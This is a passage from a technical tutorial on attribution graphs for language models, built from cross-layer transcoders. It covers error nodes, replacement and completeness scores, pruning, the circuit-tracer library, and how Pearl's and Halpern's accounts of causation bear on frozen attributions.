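3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output. The difference is the error vector.
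4. Replace each MLP with its reconstruction plus the error vector, and fix the attention patterns and scales at their recorded values.

In step 2, the transcoder takes activations from the original run as input. In a full replacement model, each layer's features are instead computed from earlier reconstructions, so errors accumulate. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59% for the cross-layer transcoder it trained for GPT-2 Small.

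### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error vectors, and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a "virtual weight":

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{T}\,J_{\ell}\,d_s^{\,\ell}$$

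The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source feature's contribution to the MLP output of layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. If the target is a logit, the token's unembedding vector replaces $e_t$. Embeddings and error vectors have no activation to multiply by, so they enter unscaled.

The matrix $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how the residual stream where the target reads would respond to a small change where layer $\ell$ writes. Before taking these derivatives, the software applies a stop-gradient to MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization scales, so differentiation treats them as constants. PyTorch implements a stop-gradient with `.detach()`.

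With all three blocked, a change can travel only by staying in the residual stream or by passing through the OV circuit of an attention head. The Jacobian is therefore a sum over paths $p$, and each path is a product of steps:

$$J_\ell = \sum_{p} \pi_n \cdots \pi_2\,\pi_1, \qquad \pi_i = I \;\;\text{or}\;\; \pi_i = \frac{A^{h}_{ij}}{s_j}\,W_O^{h} W_V^{h}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents a step along the residual stream. The other expression represents a step through head $h$ from position $j$ to position $i$, where $s_j$ is the normalization scale at the head's input. The formula assumes that the weights already include $\gamma$ and the mean subtraction. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the scales but omit them from their written expansion. If the target's input is normalized, as in many open transcoders, the result is also divided by the scale at that input.

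In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features at the same position and four attention layers apart have $13^4 = 28{,}561$ paths between them, even without counting detours through other positions. A single backward pass sums them all, so they don't need to be listed one by one. The software sets the gradient to $e_t$ at the point where the target reads and propagates it backward. The edge from a source is the dot product of the source's output and the gradient that arrives where the source writes. One pass yields every edge into one target, so the computation grows with the number of active features.

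The stop-gradient on the MLP outputs limits each edge to the direct effect of one node on another. Without it, the gradient would also flow through the MLPs, and an edge would include effects that pass through intermediate features. The graph represents those effects as paths of several edges.

Attention heads are not nodes in the graph. DLA attributes a head's output to the head itself, while the graph attributes it to the token, feature or error vector whose content the head copied. An edge from a feature to a logit can therefore run through several heads, and its size may differ from the feature's DLA value.

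### One target worked through

Suppose a target feature has three sources. The first is a feature at an earlier position with an activation of 2.0. An attention head carries this feature's output to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.6. The product of the source's decoder vector, the head's OV circuit and the target's encoder vector is 1.5. The normalization scale is 1.2 at the target and, to keep the example short, 1 at the head's input. The second source is a feature at the target's position, and the third is an error node.

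| Source | Activation | Attention weight | Weight product | Scale | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at an earlier position | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Feature at the same position | 1.5 | – | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | | 2.4 |

The total of 2.4 is the target's pre-activation, its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold. This holds for every feature in an unpruned graph:

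$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

(Ameisen and colleagues print this formula with $w$ in place of $A$, which would leave out the sources' activations.) Any bias vectors in the model or the transcoder add a constant that may not belong to any node, so a comparison has to allow for it.

In the table, the attention weight of 0.6, the normalization scale of 1.2, and the error vector behind the 0.48 are frozen. The weight products 1.5 and 0.4 come from learned parameters, so they are the same on every prompt where the content travels by the same path. Only the activations 2.0 and 1.5 are treated as variables. The graph therefore has no edges showing what caused the attention weight or the scale.

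Even inside the local replacement model, the target's threshold can make an edge's weight differ from the effect of removing its source. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the target's incoming edges sum to 2.4, so its activation is 2.4. The edge from the first source is 1.5. If that source becomes inactive, the remaining edges sum to 0.9, which is below the threshold, and the target's activation drops by the full 2.4 to zero.

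### Why an exact total is no evidence for the mechanism

The local replacement model reproduces the original activations layer by layer. The first MLP's reconstruction plus its error vector equals its true output, so the next layer receives the correct input, and the same reasoning applies at each layer up to the logits. This holds whatever the transcoder has learned. Even if all the decoder vectors were zero, the error vectors would hold the complete MLP outputs, and the logits would still be exact. Comparing the logits with the original model's can therefore reveal a bug in the code, but not a bad transcoder.

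A transcoder can have small errors and still compute its outputs differently from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a note Olah describes as very preliminary, gives a simple example. The original model takes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately. The transcoder's training data contain one point, with ones in its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, far more often than chance would produce. The transcoder learns a feature that recognizes this point and outputs the entire answer, which reduces the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

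At this point the output is nearly right, but the edges are wrong. In the original model, the first output depends only on the first input. The special feature reads the sum of all three inputs, so an attribution through it would give each input a third of the credit for the first output. Olah largely removed the problem in the toy model by also training the transcoder to match the original model's derivatives.

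Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps of the model's computation. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer model by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first MLP layer computes parts of the two XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The original model, however, can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

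The sparsity penalty encourages shortcuts through early features because they often incur a smaller penalty than the true sequence of steps. A feature that writes vectors of equal length to four layers has a combined decoder length only twice that of a feature writing to one layer, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur about four times the penalty of one.

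It is harder to say how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. Lange and colleagues compared a cross-layer and a per-layer set of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. With the cross-layer set, features in layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all of the contribution to the top logit, while with the per-layer set, in which each transcoder covers a single layer, all layers contributed about equally. Some of this concentration is intended. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph, which the cross-layer graph merged into features of layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

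Goodfire's results on GPT-2 Small support the same conclusion. Goodfire reused the prompts from the earlier greater-than study, in which the model completes the end year of a war. One influential transcoder feature contributed to the prediction only when the last two digits of the start year were between 06 and 14, whereas the neurons in the earlier study were more general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who reviewed replications by five research groups in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), think this narrowness probably arises because training rewards sparse features.

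### What error nodes contain and what they hide

Each error node holds the error vector for one layer and position, so a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 720 error nodes. Their outgoing edges are as easy to compute as any others because the vector is known. They have no incoming edges because the transcoder doesn't provide a formula for how the error depends on the MLP's input.

Features elsewhere in the same graph may contribute to an error vector. In the earlier example, where the target has a pre-activation of 2.4, suppose that the same-position feature also excites some neurons in an MLP between itself and the target. If the transcoder has no feature for what these neurons compute, their output ends up in the error vector, where it accounts for the error node's contribution of 0.4. Removing the same-position feature would then lower the target's pre-activation by 0.9, even with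 all attention patterns and scales frozen. The graph attributes 0.5 to that feature and 0.4 to the error node, so the feature's share of the input appears to be 21% when it is actually 38%.

An error can also be negative. If the transcoder estimates an MLP's contribution to some target as 2.3 when the true value is 2.0, the error node contributes −0.3. A large error edge may therefore mean either that a feature is missing or that the listed features contribute too much.

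The worst case in Ameisen and colleagues' paper is a request for Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a malicious office macro, with the harmful part disguised by scrambled letters and capitals. The model refuses. Refusal features are active at the start of its answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognized the request. The transcoder had seen little text of this kind in training. This is unfortunate because unusual inputs are often the ones that people investigating a model's safety want explained.

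Ordinary prompts can have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues report that "in many cases, error nodes are simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a related difficulty in circuits made from sparse autoencoders, where removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part doesn't work without them.

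Average reconstruction errors, such as the 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, give only a rough idea of the risk, because the error can differ greatly between layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Cross-Layer TopK*, using Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When the transcoder could use the same number of features in every layer, it left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last. Errors were largest in the middle of the model, where one would expect many of the intermediate steps that a graph is supposed to reveal. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text.

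### Influence, completeness and replacement

A reconstruction error matters to a graph only as far as later features read it. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues first compute how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum. In the worked example, the edges 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.625, 0.208 and 0.167. The strength of a path is the product of its normalized edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of normalized edges, with a row for each target, the influences are

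$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Two scores summarize the role of the error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues give exact definitions for a single logit $t$:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the logit that starts at the prompt's token embeddings. Every path traced back from the logit ends at an embedding or an error node, since only these have no inputs, so the remaining share comes from the errors. The **completeness score** is a weighted average of $f_v$, the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from features and embeddings, over all nodes that have inputs. Each node's weight is its influence on the logit, and the logit itself has a weight of one.

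Suppose the target feature in the example is the only input to a logit. The earlier-position feature gets 80% of its own input from embeddings and 20% from another error node, and the same-position feature gets all of its input from embeddings. The replacement score is

$$0.625 \times 0.8 + 0.208 \times 1 \approx 0.71$$

The completeness score is the weighted average of the shares $f_v$, which are 1 for the logit, 0.833 for the target, 0.8 for the earlier-position feature and 1 for the same-position feature. With weights of 1, 1, 0.625 and 0.208, the score is 0.90. This is higher than the replacement score because an error counts only against the node it feeds directly, while the replacement score excludes any path that contains an error.

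For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that each step contains about as much error in both graphs. Most of the difference in replacement scores can be explained by path length instead. If a share $f$ of the influence survives each step, roughly $f^n$ survives $n$ steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. These lengths give $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported scores. Shorter paths are good if the transcoder has merged repetitions of one feature, but harmful if it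 has skipped a real step. The XOR transcoder that left out the second layer has no reconstruction error, so a graph built from it would get 1.0 on both scores even though it skips a step.

A perfect replacement score is possible without any transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, with a modified backward pass for their activation functions. A graph that includes all the neurons leaves nothing unexplained and has a replacement score of 1.0, but it is enormous and many of its nodes have no clear meaning. When both methods were limited to 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, scored higher than the strongest neurons, while transcoders with a fixed number of active features did not. A replacement score therefore means little unless we know how many units were active and whether people can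 interpret them.

### Pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability, and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then recompute the influences and keep the edges that account for 98% of what is left. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

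Pruned nodes count as errors when the scores are recomputed. For the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the trade-off looked like this:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The way pruned features are counted can affect the score. Lindsey and colleagues add each pruned feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. A pruned feature that contributed 0.3 can then cancel an error of −0.3, so that neither counts toward the score. It is safer to compare scores between unpruned graphs, or between graphs pruned by the same code with the same thresholds.

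### Measurements on newer open models

Zhuo and colleagues computed scores for Qwen3-8B-Base with four cross-layer transcoders, each with 32,768 features per layer. The transcoders differ in how they choose the active features. JumpReLU uses learned thresholds, and the other three use variants of TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Per-Layer TopK keeps ten in each layer, Cross-Layer TopK keeps the strongest 360 per token across all layers, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed total across each training batch and switches to thresholds after training.

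| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best of the four, 38% of the influence on the predicted token started at an error node. Completeness is close to 0.9 for all four, so looking at it alone would make the graphs seem better. A lower reconstruction error doesn't always come with a higher replacement score. JumpReLU reconstructs the MLP outputs worst but has the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

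The scores are averages over 100 prompts, and the choice of prompts probably affects the results. For each prompt, the model had to predict the next token correctly but not too confidently, and that token had to be rare and absent from the prompt. Requiring it to be absent excludes simple copying, for which a graph with frozen attention patterns would be least informative.

Smaller models have somewhat higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. But scores from different sets of prompts are hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which uses features that summarize whole turns, finds that both scores rise with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four and six turns.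 The cause is unknown. One suggested explanation is that token embeddings account for less of the influence in long texts. If so, the higher scores wouldn't mean that the features explain more.

It is also unclear how to train for better graphs. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

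### Building graphs with circuit-tracer

Most people who want a graph of an open model don't need to write this code, because the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs. The user provides a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The supported sets include per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma and Llama models. Users can do the same for two of these models on the website Neuronpedia without programming.

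Several default settings influence what the graph shows:

- **Targets.** The library attributes from the ten most likely next tokens, or from the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability if that set is smaller. It can also attribute from a difference between two logits.
- **Centring.** Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain that the method centres the unembedding, as older versions of TransformerLens did. The edges into a logit node therefore describe how far the token's logit lies above the vocabulary's average.
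- **Size.** The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so the user can limit how many the library attributes from. Hanna and Ameisen stopped at the 7,500 most influential. Their graphs took between a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.
- **Pruning.** The user sets the shares of node and edge influence to keep. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues use 80% and 95% in their example, while Hanna and Ameisen used 80% and 98%.

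The choice of target can change which features seem important in a graph. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen3-14B continues with "an" because it is planning to write "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" feed features that promote "an", but only a modest share of the total influence runs through the "accountant" features. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the rest comes from features that promote articles in general, raising "a" and "an" alike. Attributing from the difference between the two logits should remove most of this shared influence, as it does in DLA.

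### What to check first in a published graph

We would begin with the error nodes on the path that the claim is about. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues reproduced a result in which a model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" through features for Texas. To judge the step from "Dallas" to "Texas", we would add up the edges from error nodes into the Texas features. If error nodes supply a tenth of the input, the step is well supported within the graph, but if they supply half, something important may be missing between the two, whatever the average scores are. The same applies to each later step.

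The replacement and completeness scores of the whole graph come next, together with the kind of transcoder, the number of active features and the pruning thresholds. These scores don't apply to the simplified diagram that usually appears in a paper, for which researchers select some of the nodes and group similar features by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their selected subgraphs explain, because the selections leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem.

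A standard attribution graph also leaves out inactive features, so it can't show when an output depends on a feature being off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and it may answer a question because those features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a well-known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", which a reader can't do with a single published graph.

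Readers who have the unpruned graph can also add up the incoming edges of a few features and compare each total with the feature's recorded pre-activation. A mismatch that biases don't explain points to a mistake in the computation, such as recomputing a normalization scale or failing to detach an attention pattern.

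## Deciding what causal claim a frozen attribution supports

Suppose a correctly computed attribution graph contains an edge of 1.0 from a feature to the logit of the predicted token. Removing the feature would not necessarily lower the logit by 1.0, because the attention patterns and normalization scales, which the graph holds fixed, would probably change too. Research on causation offers definitions for stating what the 1.0 means, and some of its standard puzzle cases have the same structure as this one.

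### Total, direct and path-specific effects

The total effect of a component is the change in the output when the component changes and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change when the variables in between keep their actual values. Write $X$ for the component, $x'$ for its new value, $M$ for the variables in between and $m$ for their actual values. If $Y[\ldots]$ is the output after we set the variables in the brackets, and we count effects as drops, then

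$$\text{total} = Y - Y[X \leftarrow x'], \qquad \text{direct} = Y - Y[X \leftarrow x',\; M \leftarrow m]$$

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill could therefore raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly, and its total effect would depend on how likely the women taking it would be to become pregnant without it.

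An attention head can produce the same conflict. Suppose a head reads from two earlier positions. A feature at position 1 writes content that would add 2 to a logit at an attention weight of 1, and position 2 holds content that would add 4 at the same weight. The rest of the model adds 2 to the logit. The feature also raises position 1's attention score by 1.1, so the head attends equally to both positions. Without the feature, the attention weights would be 0.25 on position 1 and 0.75 on position 2.

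| Feature's content | Attention pattern | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.5 / 0.5 (actual) | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.0 |
| Removed | 0.25 / 0.75 (live) | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5.0 |
| Removed | 0.5 / 0.5 (frozen) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4.0 |
| Present | 0.25 / 0.75 (as if the feature were absent) | 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 |

The feature's total effect is zero. If we treat the attention pattern as the mediator, the feature's direct effect is 1.0, which is the number a frozen attribution gives.

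A direct effect also depends on the values at which we hold the intermediate variables. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no direct effect if we hold the patient's aspirin at its untreated level of zero, but it has one if we prescribe aspirin with or without the drug. Pearl calls the first a natural direct effect, because the intermediate variable keeps the value it had before the change, and the second a controlled direct effect. A frozen attribution is a natural direct effect that starts from the actual run. If we held the pattern at 0.25 and 0.75 instead, removing the feature's content would lower the logit by 0.5, from 5.5 to 5.0.

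For the same reason, direct and indirect effects don't simply add up to the total effect. Starting from the actual run, removing the content lowers the logit by 1.0, and changing only the pattern raises it by 0.5. The sum is a drop of 0.5, but the total effect is zero. Pearl proved that the two effects do sum to the total if we measure one of them from the opposite starting point. With the content already removed, changing the pattern raises the logit from 4.0 to 5.0, which exactly offsets the drop of 1.0. The claim that the feature lowers the logit by 1.0 through attention is therefore true only when the content has already been removed.

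A path-specific effect extends the idea from variables to paths. We choose some paths, let the change travel along them, and keep the original inputs on every other path. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) do this in transformers by conceptually giving each path its own copy of the prompt and replacing the prompt only in selected copies. An edge in an attribution graph is also a path-specific effect, in which the change travels only along the residual stream and through OV circuits.

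The version of path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) blocks different paths than an attribution graph does. It freezes the other attention heads but recomputes MLP layers and LayerNorm. It therefore removes the part of a feature's influence that a later head copies forward, which an attribution graph includes in the edge. It keeps influence that passes through a later MLP, which the graph leaves out of the edge.

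The choice of what to hold fixed also matters for DLA. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) prove that DLA equals the direct effect of replacing a layer's output with zeros. However, unlike Baroni and colleagues, they hold the final normalization scale constant in both calculations.

### Two choices built into every edge

For an edge from source $s$ to target $t$, let $W$ stand for the attention patterns, the normalization scales, the error vectors and the activations of all other features, and let $w$ stand for their actual values. The edge formula then amounts to

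$$A_{s\to t} = h_t - h_t[a_s \leftarrow 0,\; W \leftarrow w]$$

This equation is exact, but it contains two choices that a reader may not share.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero a principled contrast, or replacement value, only for units that are zero by default, such as dictionary features. A feature that is off on most tokens qualifies, but a whole attention head does not, because its output is almost never a vector of zeros. Alternatives include the component's average output and its output on another prompt. Averages can be unrealistic too. For example, if two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where they never are.

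In a frozen attribution, switching to another contrast takes only a subtraction. If a head's DLA is 2.3 on this prompt and its average output would give 2.0, the head contributes 0.3 more than usual. Both numbers are correct, but the 2.3 is poor evidence that the head did anything specific to the prompt. Similarly, suppose a feature has an activation of 2.0 and an edge of 1.5. If its activation on a contrasting prompt is 1.6, the difference in activation accounts for only 0.3 of the target's input.

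The other choice is to treat the pre-activation as the outcome. A source can contribute to the pre-activation without affecting whether the target is active. Suppose a target has a threshold of 1.0 and receives 0.5 from one source and 0.4 from the others. The source's contribution is positive, but the target's activation is zero with or without it. Standard graphs omit inactive targets, though researchers can add them to study suppressed features. The same can happen with an active target. If its pre-activation is 2.4, removing an input of 0.5 leaves it at 1.9, which is still above the threshold.

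Measuring effects only on the final output can hide the inputs to intermediate features. Mueller examined a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that continues numbered lists. The original analysis kept only components that affected the predicted token, so an important feature for "the next item in a sequence" appeared with no inputs. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead, the new circuit included earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. An attribution graph shows the local inputs to every feature it contains.

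### Actual causation and the two rock-throwers

A frozen attribution concerns one prompt, so the relevant notion is actual causation, which is about particular events. For example, "his smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation, while "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim. The usual legal test for actual causation is the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

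The but-for test gives the wrong answer in a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so whether the bottle shattered didn't depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw clearly caused it to shatter. Philosophers call this preemption, because Suzy's throw prevented the backup, Billy's throw, from shattering the bottle.

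Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles the case by allowing us to hold other variables at their actual values during the test. The definition applies to a causal model $\mathcal{M}$, a set of equations that determine each variable from others, in a context $u$. For a language model, the equations are the steps of the forward pass and the context is the prompt. $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

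1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$, such that $\varphi$ fails when we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at $w$. In symbols, $(\mathcal{M},u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. $X$ is minimal. If it consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

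The set $W$ may be empty, so any individual variable that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause. Halpern calls $W$, together with the values in the second condition, a witness.

To apply this to the bottle, we need variables for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Test | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
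|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (actual) | Yes | No | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock held at "doesn't hit" | No | No | Intact |
| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Shatters |

The third row makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because if he hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have shattered no matter which variables were held at their actual values. Earlier versions of the definition also let researchers set variables to values other than their actual ones, and needed a further condition to exclude Billy's throw.

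### Applying the definition to a frozen attribution

The feature in the attention example passes the same kind of test. Suppose the outcome is "the logit is at least 4.5". This threshold might matter because the runner-up token's logit is just below it. Removing the feature with nothing frozen leaves the logit at 5.0, so the feature is not a but-for cause. Removing it with the attention pattern frozen lowers the logit to 4.0, and the outcome no longer holds. The feature is therefore an actual cause, and the frozen pattern is part of the witness.

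More generally, a frozen attribution gives the result of one of the tests that Halpern's definition allows. If removing the source would change the outcome with the frozen quantities held fixed, we have found a witness, and the definition requires only one. McGrath and colleagues suggested actual causation as a framework for the related problem of deciding whether to credit a layer or the later layers that compensate when it is removed.

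But a positive contribution doesn't by itself make a feature a cause, because the definition requires an outcome that either occurs or doesn't. If the outcome were "the logit is at least 3.5", the feature would still contribute 1.0 but wouldn't be a cause. Halpern gives an example in which the contributions are additive and stay the same, but the causes change with the threshold. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the first is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are.

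Other definitions treat the last case differently. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. On a simple reading, each company is a cause when 50 kilograms is enough. Halpern doesn't claim to have found the right definition and knows of no convincing way to argue for one. It seems best to state the outcome and the held variables, so that readers who prefer another definition can still use the result.

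Sparse dictionaries add a more serious complication. Suppose an MLP adds 3 to a logit, and a transcoder splits this into 5 from a feature and −2 from the error vector. If we hold the error fixed, removing the feature lowers the logit by 5. But if we added an arbitrary vector to the reconstruction and subtracted it from the error, removing that vector would also change the logit by the vector's contribution. The test therefore shows that removing the feature's vector would matter, but not that the MLP computed anything corresponding to the feature's label. Halpern's definition is relative to a choice of variables, and evidence that the features are good variables has to come from elsewhere.

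A chain of edges doesn't by itself show that the last node depends on the first. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder too. Similarly, a feature in an attribution graph might add 1.0 to a logit through an intermediate feature and subtract 1.0 through a direct edge. Each edge is a correct local claim, but the two contributions cancel, so the path through the intermediate feature doesn't show that the logit depends on the first feature. Mueller recommends treating edges as local claims unless all the influence has to pass through the intermediate node.

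### Why a zero cannot refute a causal claim

Halpern's definition lets us choose a different set $W$ of variables to hold fixed for each suspected cause. A frozen method uses nearly the same $W$ for all of them, and always includes the attention patterns and normalization scales. A component that affects the output only by changing these therefore gets an attribution of zero, although it may pass the ordinary but-for test, in which $W$ is empty.

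Halpern describes a similar failure in an earlier definition by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which tests one causal path at a time and freezes every variable off that path. Suppose $A$ switches on both $B$ and $C$, and either of these is enough to switch on $D$. Without $A$, $D$ stays off, so $A$ is a but-for cause of $D$. But when we test the path through $B$, we hold $C$ on, so $D$ stays on even without $A$. The same happens when we test the path through $C$. Freezing too much can therefore hide even a cause that ordinary deletion would reveal.

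The natural remedy is to try many sets of held variables, but the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no efficient general procedure is known. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) limits the search by specifying in advance which variables can be causes and which can be held. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also adopts Halpern's modified definition, partly because its computational complexity is lower than that of the earlier versions.

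The most useful additional test of an attribution is usually to measure the component's total effect, with nothing frozen. Even if the frozen attribution and the total effect are both zero, the component could still be a cause when a different set of quantities is frozen, such as one that keeps later layers from compensating. A zero supports only the claim that the component had no effect along the paths left open.

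### Can an impossible state reveal a cause?

One may object that the decisive test in the attention example puts the model in a state it couldn't reach. Without the feature, the attention scores imply weights of 0.25 and 0.75, but the test keeps them at 0.5 and 0.5. Why should the model's output in this contradictory state tell us anything about what caused its actual output?

Halpern's definition permits states that violate the model's equations, and the rock-throwing example needs one. In the decisive test, Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, but his rock still doesn't hit. Every intervention overrides some equation. Setting a feature to zero, as ablation experiments routinely do, overrides the encoder's computation of its activation. If overriding an equation invalidated a test, most causal experiments on neural networks would be invalid too.

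This reply doesn't settle the matter, because Halpern discusses a case where the definition gives an answer most people would reject. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. Victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, Victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as an actual cause of survival. But Assassin wouldn't have added the poison without the antidote. The attention example can be described the same way, since the feature's content makes up for a loss that the feature itself caused by drawing attention away from position 2.

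It can also be described like Suzy's throw, with position 2 as a backup that would have supplied more of the logit if the feature hadn't drawn attention away. Both descriptions fit because the two stories have the same equations. If we replace "Suzy throws" with "Bodyguard adds the antidote" and "Billy's rock hits" with "there is no poison", the rules for the bottle become the rules for Victim's survival. The equations therefore can't explain why people judge the two cases differently. Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that a theory of causation needs more than equations, and added assumptions about what is normal.

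In a later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, a witness counts only if the state it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. Poison without the antidote is abnormal because it contradicts Assassin's plan, so the antidote is no longer a cause. Billy's rock missing the bottle seems much less abnormal.

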